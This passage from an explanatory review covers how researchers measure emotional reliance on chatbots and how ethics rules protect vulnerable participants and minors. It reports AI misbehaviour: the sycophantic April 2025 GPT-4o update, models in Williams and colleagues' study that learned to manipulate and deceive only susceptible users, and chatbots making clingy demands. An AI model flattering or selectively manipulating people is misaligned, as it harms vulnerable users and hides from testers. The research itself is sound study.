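In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) searched more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations for signs of emotion, such as a user saying they were lonely or the chatbot calling them "honey". This study was OpenAI's half of the project that also produced the month-long trial of voice and text.

The team used 25 classifiers. Each is a question about a conversation, which a language model answers with yes, no or unsure. Five broad classifiers cover loneliness, vulnerability, low self-esteem, problematic use and possible dependence. Of the 20 specific ones, twelve cover the user's messages (for example, distress when the chatbot is unavailable), six cover the chatbot's messages (for example, pet names or clingy demands), and two cover exchanges between them, such as agreeing to be someone's girlfriend.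 The team ran a specific classifier only if the answer to a related broad one was yes. Most conversations have little emotional content and needed only the five broad questions, so the whole search took about 36 million answers, or roughly 12 per conversation instead of 25. However, the team did not run the specific classifiers on conversations that the broad ones missed.

Long conversations also cause trouble. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 1% of messages, and one flag is enough to mark the whole conversation. It would then wrongly mark about 10% of conversations with ten messages and 63% of those with 100. Heavy users tend to have longer conversations, so they would look more emotional even if they weren't. As a check, Phang and colleagues calculated the chance that a random sample of *K* messages from a conversation would include a flagged one. For a conversation with *N* messages,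 of which *m* are flagged:

*score* = 1 − C(*N* − *m*, *K*) ÷ C(*N*, *K*)

C(*N*, *K*) is the number of ways to choose *K* messages from *N*. If *K* is ten, a conversation with one flag in 100 messages would score 0.1 instead of 1. When the team applied this correction to conversations from the trial, the heaviest users' scores fell somewhat, but the overall pattern stayed the same. For the live platform, the classifiers process each conversation as a whole. This avoids accumulating errors across messages, but longer conversations still give the classifiers more text to flag.

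To protect privacy, no human read the conversations from the live platform, so nobody could check whether a user whose conversation was flagged had been joking. The software stored only the labels, attached to an internal user number that let the researchers follow a person over time and match the labels with survey answers. The team had tested the classifiers on only a small set of internal examples. Some evidence supports the labels. Among about 400 people with both labels and survey answers, those who called ChatGPT a friend triggered the classifiers more often.

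### Why a few users account for most emotional use

Phang and colleagues focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud. They defined power users as people who ranked among the top 1,000 senders of voice messages on at least one day, and compared them with a random sample of voice users.

In a survey of 4,076 people, the two groups gave similar answers. Power users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend, but most people in both groups did not. The survey appeared only on ChatGPT's website, so it missed people who never used the site. These may have included some users of the voice feature, which was at first available only on phones.

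The results from the logs varied much more between users. Among about 6,000 power users who spoke mostly English, the majority triggered most classifiers in fewer than 1% of their conversations. The top tenth of users for each classifier triggered it regularly, and a few did so in more than half of their conversations.

Heavy users can dominate the total because they both talk more and talk more emotionally. Take 1,000 invented users. Nine hundred have 30 conversations a month, 1% of them emotional, and the other 100 have 150 conversations a month, 30% of them emotional:

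900 × 30 × 0.01 = 270 emotional conversations

100 × 150 × 0.30 = 4,500 emotional conversations

A tenth of the users produce 94% of the emotional conversations. On average, 3.9% of a user's conversations are emotional, but that rate isn't typical of either that tenth or the rest.

The team followed the power users for three months and fitted a line to each person's daily rate for each classifier. Most lines were flat or fell slightly, and a few rose. Because people entered the group on a day of exceptionally heavy use, some would probably have returned towards their usual habits whatever the chatbot did. For those whose emotional use grew, the team could not tell from the logs whether the chatbot or a problem at home had caused the increase.

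The study also contains an unusually clear example of selection, in which people with different needs choose different products. In an earlier sample of 398,707 conversations, most classifiers fired three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text. But when the researchers assigned voice at random in the trial, they found no clear increase in emotional conversations with it. They concluded that people who want emotional conversations tend to choose voice.

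### How many people it takes to see a rare harm

The gravest harms may affect so few users that even a large trial records none. Suppose a harm affects a share *p* of users. The chance that *n* participants all escape it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the limit is about 3/*n*. Kirk and colleagues' trial began with 1,996 people. If none of them had had a mental health crisis, a rate of up to about 0.15% (3 ÷ 1,996) would still have been compatible with the result, which is 1.2 million people among 800 million users. Only about 800 participants had one of the warm chatbots, so the limit for those versions would be nearly 0.4%.

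Showing that a chatbot causes a rare harm takes many more people, because some users would have come to harm anyway. A trial would need about 15,700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the rate of harm from 0.15% to 0.30%.

Logs are large enough for researchers to count such cases. In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates for ChatGPT in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*. The table's last column applies these estimates to 800 million weekly users.

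| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People a week |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The rows may overlap, so adding them up could count some people twice. The suicide row also uses two definitions, since OpenAI counted only explicit signs when counting users but both explicit and implicit signs when counting messages.

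As with the labels on Reddit posts, false alarms can distort a count of something rare. If 0.15% of users are real cases, wrongly flagging 0.1% of the rest would add about 1,000 false cases for every 1,500 real ones. OpenAI acknowledged that small differences in measurement can change its estimates considerably. Outsiders cannot check those estimates without access to the conversations.

The estimates also cover only a single week. Over a year, the share of a stable group of users who showed heightened attachment would be 0.15% if the same people did so every week, and 7.8% (52 × 0.15%) if different people did so each week. The true share lies somewhere between, and it matters a great deal whether a company has a small group of users with lasting problems or a large group with brief ones.

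OpenAI's 0.15% for attachment is far below the 23% of participants who showed signals of dependency in Kirk and colleagues' trial, but the two figures measure different things. OpenAI looked for signs such as an exclusive attachment that comes at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations. The trial compared the direction of people's ratings over four weeks, and many of those people may have been well. A log search also misses people who are deeply attached but never write anything that reveals it. The psychosis and suicide estimates don't measure how many people ChatGPT made worse, since people in crisis also turn to it for help.

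### What Character.AI users report

Independent researchers rarely get access to company logs, so they ask users to answer questions and donate their chats. For *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (2025), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, 237 of whom donated chats containing 464,687 messages in total. *Nature Human Behaviour* has since published the study, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026).

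In the study, 11.8% of participants said they used AI mainly for companionship, but among those who donated their chats, 92.9% had chats that showed it. These figures match the gap quoted earlier as a finding about students, although the participants were adult Character.AI users. Those who donated chats may also not be typical of the rest. When all the participants described their chatbot in their own words, 51.0% used terms such as "friend" or "partner". Some of the chats were romantic role-play, which a user may see as writing a story.

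People who used the app mainly for companionship had lower wellbeing than other users, by 0.48 (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.70), after the researchers adjusted for age, gender, relationship status, intensity of use and how long people had used chatbots. The wellbeing gap between single people and those in relationships was almost the same, at 0.47. Using the app for companionship was also associated with lower wellbeing when the researchers identified it from people's own descriptions or from their chats, so the result does not depend on a single survey question.

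More intense use in general went with higher wellbeing, which seems to contradict the MIT trial, where people who spent more time with ChatGPT did worse. The difference may be partly due to how Zhang and colleagues measured intensity. They adapted a questionnaire about Facebook that covers how much an activity is part of someone's daily life and how proud they are of it, and contented people may be more willing to say they are proud of a hobby. In the analysis based on donated chats, intensity had no clear association with wellbeing.

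The paper reports that the link between companionship and low wellbeing was stronger among intense users. A reader might take this to mean that intense companionship users were worse off than occasional ones. The coefficients show something else:

change in wellbeing with intensity, other users: +0.30

change in wellbeing with intensity, companionship users: 0.30 − 0.31 = −0.01

Light and intense companionship users reported about the same wellbeing. The gap between companionship users and other users widened with intensity because, among the other users, intense users reported higher wellbeing than light ones. Companionship users' wellbeing fell as they told the chatbot more personal things (0.08 − 0.38 = −0.30). Both results depend on defining companionship by people's stated main purpose, which leaves about 133 companionship users. Neither was significant when the team used people's free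 descriptions instead.

Coverage of the study has also claimed more than the results support. Stanford HAI reports that intense use was associated with poor wellbeing among people with small social networks. In the paper's model, however, intense use was associated with higher wellbeing, and the association was stronger for people with small networks (about 0.36 at one standard deviation below average network size, against 0.14 at one standard deviation above). Zhang and colleagues interpret the coefficient behind this difference as a sign that friends do less for the wellbeing of people who use chatbots intensely, which is equally consistent with the arithmetic.

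These findings don't show that companionship chatbots lower wellbeing, because people who are already unhappy may seek a companion and confide in it more. The researchers acknowledge this possibility, which is called reverse causation. The chats make it a serious possibility, since 60.8% of conversations with a lot of personal disclosure involved emotional distress and 18.0% involved suicidal thoughts, and such troubles often begin long before someone downloads an app.

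### The same users a year later

Surveying the same people twice can help show whether chatbot use affects wellbeing, because a change in use that comes before a change in wellbeing is more likely to have caused it than one that comes after. For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and contacted them again about a year later. Only 439 (37%) replied the second time, and 108 of those had stopped using chatbots.

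Most of the loss occurred because the team could not contact the roughly 60% of original participants who were no longer active on Prolific, the website where it had recruited them. People with higher wellbeing at the start were less likely to return, as were more intense users.

The team used a Heckman correction to account for people who didn't return. They estimated each person's chance of returning from their answers in the first survey and the number of tasks they had completed on Prolific, then used these estimates to adjust the main results. Someone who has completed hundreds of tasks is more likely to answer another survey, but there is little reason to think that this experience changes how chatbots affect them. The correction relies on assumptions that the team could not test, and it can't show what happened to a person who left Prolific because of a crisis in their life. The MIT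 trial had a similar problem, since only 981 of the 2,539 people it recruited completed it.

People who used chatbots intensely at the start tended to still do so a year later, and also to use them more for companionship and confide in them more. After adjusting for earlier wellbeing and for use at that point, the team found no significant direct link between intensity at the start and wellbeing a year later. They did find a tiny negative link through continued use. One standard deviation more intensity at the start was associated with wellbeing about 0.03 standard deviations lower a year later.

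Zhang and colleagues argue that chatbots displace time with other people. In the second survey, one standard deviation more intensity went with 0.17 standard deviations less time spent with people in person, and one standard deviation more of that time went with wellbeing 0.14 to 0.15 standard deviations higher. Multiplying the two gives the indirect link:

−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

The team asked about in-person time only in the second survey, along with current chatbot use and wellbeing, so the data can't show which changed first. Someone who moved to a new city between the surveys might have seen fewer people, felt worse and talked to a chatbot more, and the calculation would give the same result. Better evidence for displacement comes from the Stanford experiment, in which people gave up AI for two weeks and saw others more, though they had mostly used ChatGPT for practical tasks. A third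 survey of companion users would let researchers check whether chatbot use in the first survey predicts less in-person time in the second and lower wellbeing in the third.

Loneliness and chatbot use may also increase each other. PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* describes a repeated-survey study that found initial evidence of both effects, though the researchers called their analysis exploratory. In one of the study's analyses, using chatbots more did not lead to weaker feelings of social connection later.

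### Replika users before and after

Researchers at Aalto University in Finland studied public posts by nearly 2,000 Reddit users who had mentioned using Replika. They compared the users' posts from the year before the first mention with those from the year after, then compared this change with the change in comparison groups of similar users. The university's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* reports that Replika users' posts came to show more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than those of the comparison groups. The Replika users also wrote more about relationships.

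The comparison group lets researchers subtract changes that affect everyone. In an invented example, if signs of loneliness rise from 4% to 7% of posts among Replika users and from 4% to 5% in the comparison group, the extra rise is two percentage points. This is Replika's effect only if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. There is good reason to doubt that, because in interviews with 18 users of AI companions, participants often said they had turned to one when they were lonely or grieving, or after a relationship broke down. Matching people on a year of earlier posts cannot account for events that begin around the time someone downloads the app, such as a divorce.

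It is uncertain how much this matters. In the surveys that PsyPost describes, people did not use chatbots more after a breakup, which is weak evidence against breakups explaining the pattern. But those surveys covered chatbots in general, and people who choose Replika may be different. The first mention on Reddit may also come months after the first conversation, and people may write more openly about sadness once they have found a forum where others do.

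Aalto calls the work one of the first causal, long-term studies of AI companions at this scale. It is stronger than a single survey because it compares each person with their own past. But it relies on an assumption about what would have happened without Replika, and Reddit data cannot confirm that assumption.

### Estimating how a chatbot responds to distress

Real conversations can also show how a chatbot behaves without the artificial pressure that simulated users apply. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 47,000 messages from conversations with Character.AI, Replika and GPT-4.1. Users donated the Character.AI and Replika conversations, while the GPT-4.1 conversations came from a controlled study in which 110 people talked to the model weekly for four weeks.

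A language model sorted each user message into one of five types, such as distress about an outside event, inner distress or a request for help. It sorted each chatbot reply into one of seven types, such as advice, a follow-up question or agreement with a belief. The researchers then estimated each chatbot's response policy, the probability of each type of reply to each type of message.

They used inverse reinforcement learning, a method that works backwards from behaviour to the rewards that would best explain it. First they measured how often each type of reply led to each type of next message. Then they searched for a set of rewards under which the observed replies would be the likeliest choices. Each possible reply *a* to a message of type *s* gets a value *Q*, which includes the rewards expected later in the conversation, and the probability of choosing it rises with that value:

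probability of *a* given *s* ∝ exp(*Q*(*s*, *a*))

If a chatbot had only two options, advice with a value of 1 and a question with a value of 0, it would give advice about 73% of the time. The values describe how the product behaves and do not reveal what its developers trained it to do. Overall, counting how often each reply followed each message predicted new conversations about as well as inverse reinforcement learning, which did better mainly for messages with little data, including some of those that matter most for safety.

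When users expressed inner distress, GPT-4.1 gave practical advice about 25 percentage points more often than Character.AI and 30 points more often than Replika, which mostly asked follow-up questions. These gaps may partly reflect who used each product and which conversations they chose to share. Only 47 Replika conversations remained after filtering, and the 98 from Character.AI involved many different characters.

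The change over time in GPT-4.1 is more informative because the same study collected every conversation. The model's probability of asking a follow-up question after a user expressed inner distress fell by 8.3 percentage points a week, or about 25 points between the first week and the fourth. Replies that set a boundary, disagreed or referred the user elsewhere became more common, though disagreement made up only 8% of that increase. The mix of messages from users did not detectably change.

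Chu and colleagues interpret the chatbot asking fewer questions as gradual disengagement from people in distress. But the chatbot remembered earlier sessions, so fewer questions may have been necessary by the fourth week. A suggestion to see a doctor may also help more than another question. On benchmarks such as ImpactBench, a chatbot loses points for inviting users to keep talking, whereas Chu and colleagues worry when it asks too little. Researchers can settle that disagreement only by finding out how users fared after each kind of reply.

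### Live experiments and the GPT-4o update

Companies can avoid the problem of selection by running an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to one of two versions of a product. Users behave as they normally would, and there can be enough of them to detect rare effects. A company with hundreds of millions of users could easily put 15,700 people in each group. Such tests also raise the separate question of whether users should first agree to take part.

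An A/B test can detect a harm only if the company measures it. Companies commonly measure whether people like the replies, how long they stay and whether they come back, and a chatbot that fosters dependence could do well on all three.

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows how an A/B test can miss harmful behaviour. OpenAI released the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, the company said that its automated tests had looked good and that an A/B test had suggested that the small number of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release. It released the update because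 of the positive results, a decision it later called wrong.

Users probably did like the update, as the A/B test indicated. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people also rated flattering replies higher, even though those replies made them less willing to make amends. The mistake was to treat approval as evidence that the model was good for people. A short test can also overstate how long a chatbot's appeal will last. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the appeal of the warm versions faded.

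OpenAI said problems with a model's behaviour would now be grounds for stopping a release, even when A/B tests look good and the evidence of a problem comes from testers' impressions. It also planned to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and let some users opt in to trying models early. These changes should make it harder to overlook a warning like the one in April, but testers must still notice a fault within a short trial, and dependence may not be visible by then. A more direct safeguard would be to run classifiers like those of Phang and colleagues on both versions in an A/B test and compare how many users show signs of emotional reliance after several weeks.

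### Training a model on users' approval

OpenAI had also added a reward to the update's training based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It concluded that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues had described the danger some months earlier in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained language models to win approval from simulated users in practical situations, including therapy-like conversations. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive when that earned better ratings. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else.

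An invented example shows why training can produce this. Suppose an honest chatbot gets a thumbs-up from 70% of users. Manipulation would annoy most people, but raises approval among the susceptible 2% to 95%. A chatbot that manipulates only them would get:

(0.98 × 70%) + (0.02 × 95%) = 70.5%

Training on ratings would favour this chatbot over the honest one, and an A/B test would show it to be slightly better. Testers who were not susceptible would see nothing wrong, because the chatbot would behave well with them.

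Williams and colleagues also tried safety training and a second language model that filtered out bad replies. These measures helped in some situations, but in others they backfired and sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The researchers simulated the users and decided how susceptible they were, so the experiments do not show how often a commercial model learns to do this with real people. To look for this behaviour, a company would have to compare how its chatbot treats different kinds of users, with enough vulnerable people in the data to detect a difference.

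## Protecting participants, above all vulnerable ones

Researchers need data from vulnerable people to find out whether a chatbot harms them, but usually exclude them from studies. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (2025), a pilot of a mental health chatbot, used typical exclusion criteria. All 299 participants had at least moderate symptoms of depression or anxiety, but the team excluded people with psychotic disorders, severe alcohol or drug problems, or suicidal thoughts serious enough to need immediate referral.

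The month-long trials of dependence recruited from the general population, where fewer people are at high risk. In the MIT trial by Fang and colleagues, 71.5% of participants had never used a companion chatbot, and after the first week their average dependence score was only 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5. The team's March 2025 analysis linked earlier use of companion chatbots to greater dependence at the end of the trial, so a sample with more such users might have become more dependent. Kirk and colleagues also warn that vulnerable users may be harmed more seriously than the people in their British trial.

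Leaving out a small group can change the result a great deal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of users are vulnerable and a chatbot harms 10% of them, but only 0.5% of everyone else. The overall rate of harm is:

(0.05 × 10%) + (0.95 × 0.5%) ≈ 1.0%

A trial without the vulnerable group would measure a harm rate of 0.5%, about half the true rate. But if researchers recruited 200 vulnerable people to correct this, they should expect about 20 of them to be harmed.

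The researchers' responsibility for those 20 depends partly on what the participants would have done otherwise. Answering questions about a companion adds little risk for a man who already talks to one every night, but giving someone their first companion exposes them to a new risk. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) avoided adding that risk by surveying people who had already used a chatbot for emotional support in the past year, and who had recently had suicidal thoughts, self-harmed or had other serious mental health problems. Nobody had to talk to a chatbot for the study. However, a survey of past use can't show what the chatbot caused, and it misses anyone who was too unwell to answer.

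### Ethical principles and the ethics board

American research ethics rests largely on the Belmont Report, which a national commission published in 1979. The report, which the US Department of Health and Human Services publishes online as *Read the Belmont Report*, sets out three principles. Respect for persons means letting people decide for themselves and protecting those who are less able to. Beneficence means avoiding harm, maximizing the benefits of research and minimizing its risks. Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who gains from it.

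There are reasons of justice both for and against including vulnerable people in studies. It would be unfair to test risky chatbots mainly on lonely people so that everyone else can use safer ones, but it is also unfair to leave lonely people with products that nobody has tested on anyone like them. The commission recognised that researchers may have to expose people to risk to learn what is harmful, but it offered no formula for deciding when this is justified.

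The commission also observed that a person's capacity to decide varies between situations and needs reassessing from time to time. This matters especially in a study of dependence, because a participant who agreed freely at the start may later find it hard to leave.

An ethics board, called an institutional review board in the United States, reviews a study's plan before recruitment starts and can approve it, require changes or reject it. Its members ask whether the researchers have reduced the risks as far as they reasonably can, whether the likely benefits justify the remaining risks, whether participants are chosen fairly, and whether people will understand what they are agreeing to. They also check the plans for protecting privacy and monitoring participants' safety. US federal rules require this review mainly for research that the government funds or regulates, so a company that pays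 for its own product tests can often run them without it.

Approval doesn't guarantee that nobody will be harmed. *Private Yet Social* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges this about its own study, in which 26 women with eating disorders used an experimental chatbot called WellnessBot for ten days.

### The added rules for children

American rules sort research with children into four categories, according to the risk and the prospect of direct benefit. Under HHS guidance, all four require a parent's or guardian's permission and the child's assent. HHS's *Subpart D — Additional Protections for Children Involved* defines assent as active agreement, so a teenager who only fails to object has not given it. A board can waive assent in some circumstances, such as when a child is too young to be asked. The Code of Federal Regulations (2015) lets a board accept one parent's permission for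 some research, though riskier studies normally need permission from both.

The limits on risk would make a trial of dependence in teenagers hard to approve. Minimal risk means no more risk than people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in routine examinations. It would be circular to argue that talking to a chatbot qualifies because more than a quarter of American teenagers use one almost daily, since the trial's purpose would be to find out how risky that everyday use is.

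If the board judged the risk to be more than minimal, it would ask how the child might benefit. A trial that gave healthy 15-year-olds a very warm AI companion to see whether they became dependent would benefit them little. For research without direct benefit, the Code of Federal Regulations (2017) allows only a minor increase over minimal risk, and the study must be likely to produce knowledge about the child's own disorder or condition. Healthy teenagers have no such disorder, so the trial would probably fall into the last category, which a board must refer to the head of HHS.

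The Belmont Report records the disagreement behind these limits. Some people thought it wrong to expose children to more than minimal risk without direct benefit to them. Others replied that such a ban would prevent research of great value to children in the future.

### Before the study starts

Researchers usually begin with screening. *A Deployable Architecture for Robot-Mediated Tasks (DART)* (2026), a study of a robot that guides therapy exercises at home, sought anxious participants but excluded anyone who showed signs of current suicide risk. The team gave those people information about mental health services and referred them to the university's counsellors. Without this step, the screening would have served the study but offered no help to the people it identified as at risk. Only four people completed the study, so it illustrates the procedure but does not show how well it works.

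Good screening targets the specific harm a study might cause. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, asked 20 South Koreans to spend 45 minutes prompting chatbots to express prejudice against graduates of regional universities, a stigmatised group to which the participants belonged. Red-teaming means deliberately eliciting harmful output. Before choosing participants from the 117 people who had expressed interest, the team used a trauma questionnaire, excluded seven people whose answers suggested symptoms such as disturbed sleep or constant alertness, and gave them details of counselling services.

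In a study of dependence, the corresponding warning signs would include a recent bereavement or repeated failures to cut down on chatbot use. But excluding everyone with those signs would leave out the people the study is meant to protect. Researchers could instead use the screening to decide how much support each person gets, such as a shorter daily limit and a weekly call from a clinician for those at higher risk.

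The informed consent form should name dependence as a risk. It could tell people that they may grow attached to the chatbot, use it more than they intended, or feel sad when they lose access to it. If every group reads the same warning, the comparison between groups should remain largely fair, even if the warning suggests symptoms to participants and somewhat raises or lowers the sadness they report.

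Warning participants is not enough to protect them. Choi and colleagues held a session to warn participants that WellnessBot might give harmful advice and to urge them to judge its replies critically. The chatbot did give replies that were unsuitable for people with eating disorders, but no participant questioned them, partly because they trusted it so much. The researchers had also asked each participant to write a plan of recovery goals for the chatbot to draw on, and two of the researchers checked every plan. One woman had listed losing weight as a goal and removed it at their request. The check probably protected her better than a general warning, because it didn't depend on her spotting the danger.

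Consent also has to cover what happens to the conversations. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) notes that donated chats may contain private details about partners and relatives who never agreed to take part. Researchers should therefore collect and keep no more than they need.

Participants must also be free to leave. *Beyond Her* (2026), a study of role-play companions, let interviewees skip questions, pause or withdraw without penalty. Kim and colleagues promised full payment to anyone who stopped early. By contrast, the UK trial paid weekly completion bonuses, which gave unhappy participants a reason to stay. Its participants also talked with the chatbot each week about whether to carry on. These conversations may help researchers study the chatbot's influence, but someone who is growing attached to a chatbot should be able to discuss leaving with someone else.

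### While the study runs

Limiting the dose is the simplest protection. The fixed schedule that Kirk and colleagues used kept each person's total to between 100 and 200 minutes over the month. Fang and colleagues set no upper limit. Their average participant talked for 5.32 minutes a day and the heaviest user for 27.65, which over 28 days makes:

28 × 5.32 ≈ 149 minutes, or 2.5 hours

28 × 27.65 ≈ 774 minutes, or 12.9 hours

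Even 12.9 hours is modest compared with the use some people describe on Reddit. A ceiling stops researchers from seeing how far use would rise, but they could set one well above ordinary use and contact anyone who reaches it. WellnessBot had no reported ceiling. Participants averaged six exchanges a day, but the highest daily total was 104. The chatbot also sent a message at 9 pm to anyone who had not yet chatted, and use peaked at that hour. Ethics boards should scrutinise features that invite vulnerable people to talk more as closely as they scrutinise the chatbot's replies.

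Researchers also have to notice when someone is in trouble. In the UK trial, every conversation had a "Report Harm" button that ended the session and alerted the team, and participants used it only for technical problems. This is reassuring about sudden upsets, such as an abusive reply, but it is weak evidence about dependence, because people becoming attached to a chatbot have little reason to report it and may not see their attachment as harm.

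Researchers can watch for harm on the participant's behalf. Choi and colleagues had two of their team read WellnessBot's conversations every day, ready to step in if it encouraged self-harm or put a life in danger, which never happened. To see realistic effects, they left other bad replies uncorrected, including inappropriate responses to users who were pleased about losing weight, and told participants about them in interviews at the end. Some women with eating disorders could therefore have believed harmful advice for up to ten days. The team could have corrected each bad reply the following day and still recorded how the participant had first reacted to it.

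Reading every conversation is practical with 26 participants but not with 2,000, so a large trial could use a classifier to pick out worrying conversations for a clinician. If participants had 2,000 conversations a day in total and the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones, the clinician would have about 20 false alarms to read each day, which is manageable.

*How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) argues that the right to withdraw is not enough, because harmful reliance can develop quickly. The paper proposes that the chatbot watch for warning signs and guide participants towards disengaging, with immediate alerts to the researchers. Such interventions change what participants experience, so if the warmer chatbot triggers more of them, the groups may look alike at the end because the safeguard worked. Researchers can deal with this by counting interventions as an outcome and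 analysing everyone in their original group. *From Reliance to Overreliance* points out that the harm from a mistaken intervention depends on the kind of intervention. An unnecessary prompt to take a break is a nuisance, but cutting someone off from a companion or alerting a third party could do real damage.

A stopping rule sets out in advance what will end a session or a whole study. In the Korean study, researchers trained in counselling psychology watched for distress and could halt the task, and a certified counselling psychologist helped design the safeguards. Participants still became considerably more distressed (*d* = 1.08), and five of the 20 reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend further support. One had a pounding heart, and others felt shame or feared for their future. Only one person asked to stop early, and 14 said that 45 minutes had been too short, so a participant's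 wish to continue is poor evidence that the study isn't harming them.

For a whole trial, an independent committee can count serious events in each group as they occur. Suppose that each group has 400 people and that 0.1% of people like them would have a mental health crisis in any given month. The expected number of crises in a group is then *m* = 400 × 0.001 = 0.4. If crises occur independently, the chance of three or more is:

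1 − e^(−*m*) × (1 + *m* + *m*²/2) ≈ 0.8%

So a rule to pause the trial after three crises in one group would rarely cause a false alarm. If the chatbot raised the rate tenfold, *m* would be 4 and the trial would pause about 76% of the time. If it only tripled the rate, the trial would pause about 12% of the time. The committee should therefore also look at more common warning signs, such as a sharp rise in someone's depression score.

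### Ending the study

In a debrief, researchers explain what they were testing and correct any false beliefs the study gave participants. Participants in the UK trial had a weekly debrief with educational material, and a longer "off-boarding" at the end that explained the study's aims and offered resources on relationships with AI. Kirk and colleagues report that 93.2% of participants agreed that they had enjoyed the study. This suggests that the team treated them well, but people can also enjoy something they are coming to depend on. To find out whether a debrief works, researchers would have to repeat some questions afterwards, such as whether participants see the chatbot as a friend.

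In the Korean study, participants did a five-minute breathing exercise after the red-teaming task, then had an interview and a debriefing. The researchers measured distress before the exercise but did not report measuring it again afterwards, so it is unclear how much these steps helped.

People who have talked to a companion for weeks may also need time to let go of it. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a paper on teenagers, calls healthy exit an unsolved problem. It adds that users may struggle to keep conversations they value or to delete sensitive ones. The UK trial offered a goodbye at the end, but its paper describes no gradual reduction in access.

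A more cautious trial could announce the final date at the outset, then reduce five conversations a week to three and later to one. The researchers would take their main measurements before the reduction began, so that it didn't affect the results. They could also randomly assign half the participants to a gradual ending and half to the usual abrupt one, which would show whether the gradual ending helps. Everyone could choose whether to keep a copy of their conversations.

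Follow-up is meant to catch problems that appear after a study ends. Kim and colleagues offered participants free counselling for a week, and nobody reported lasting distress. But participants had to ask for help themselves, and a week is short. The UK team contacted people a month after a single conversation, but it published no results from after the final session for those who had talked to the chatbot for four weeks, and so had more to lose. After a trial of dependence, researchers should contact participants, including those who dropped out, rather than wait to be asked for help, and should ask whether they have looked for another companion.

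### Learning about minors without exposing them

Even approved research with teenagers can miss those most at risk. Cha, Shukla and colleagues explain in *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"* (2026) that requiring parental permission tends to exclude these teenagers, since a parent who neglects a child is unlikely to sign a form. Teenagers may also hold back if they think their parents will see their answers. Studying parents instead is an imperfect substitute, because parents and children can want different things from a chatbot, for instance over privacy.

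The team therefore interviewed 19 social workers, therapists, psychologists and others who work with young people. Each saw two or three invented messages from a child in trouble, with two chatbot replies to each. The researchers had based the messages on documented cases of harm, including abuse, bullying and eating disorders. They asked the practitioners how they would have answered and whether each reply would leave the child better off, worse off or about the same.

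The practitioners thought a chatbot should guide children to human help rather than replace it. They valued replies that explained risks, asked about the child's circumstances and pointed to a trusted adult. They also found replies that looked acceptable but could do harm. For example, a refusal to discuss a subject, which many benchmarks count as safe, may discourage a child already reluctant to ask for help.

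These judgements are useful for writing better tests, but they are predictions. No child read the replies, and clinicians can disagree about what would help. Each example contained only one message and one reply, so the interviews provide little evidence about dependence. The researchers chose pairs of replies that differed in length, refusal and advice to seek help, so the examples don't show how often chatbots answer in each way. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and newer models have since replaced those that produced the replies.

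Other approaches lose different things.

| Approach | What researchers can learn | What they lose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading teenagers' own posts | How young people describe losing control | Verified ages, typical users and evidence of cause |
| Interviewing young adults about their teens | How use developed over several years | Accurate memories and experience of current products |
| Adults or language models posing as minors | How a chatbot treats a supposed child | Any effect on a real child |
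| Surveying teenagers who already use chatbots | Patterns of use, sleep and friendship | Evidence of cause, and those whose parents refuse |
| Testing a protective feature on existing users | Whether less exposure improves sleep or mood | The effect of starting to use a chatbot |

*Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) takes the approach in the first row. It compares teenagers' descriptions of their chatbot use with the six components of behavioural addiction, and reports intense attachment, which it distinguishes from overuse of games or social media. Like other Reddit samples, this one leaves out people who have not recognised a problem.

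The last approach in the table seems the most promising for establishing cause. Researchers could recruit teenagers who already use a companion and randomly give half of them a night-time limit or a less clingy version. Nobody would get a riskier product than the one they had chosen, and some might benefit directly, which would make approval easier. The limit could still distress a teenager who relies on the companion at night, so the safeguards for adults would apply too, along with parental permission and the teenager's assent.

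### Three experiments that caused an outcry

Facebook's emotional contagion study became the standard example of research without meaningful consent. For a week in January 2012, the company ran an experiment on 689,003 users, showing some of them fewer emotionally positive posts and others fewer negative ones. Adam Kramer of Facebook and two academic colleagues published the results in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2014. People who saw fewer positive posts wrote about one fewer positive word per thousand.

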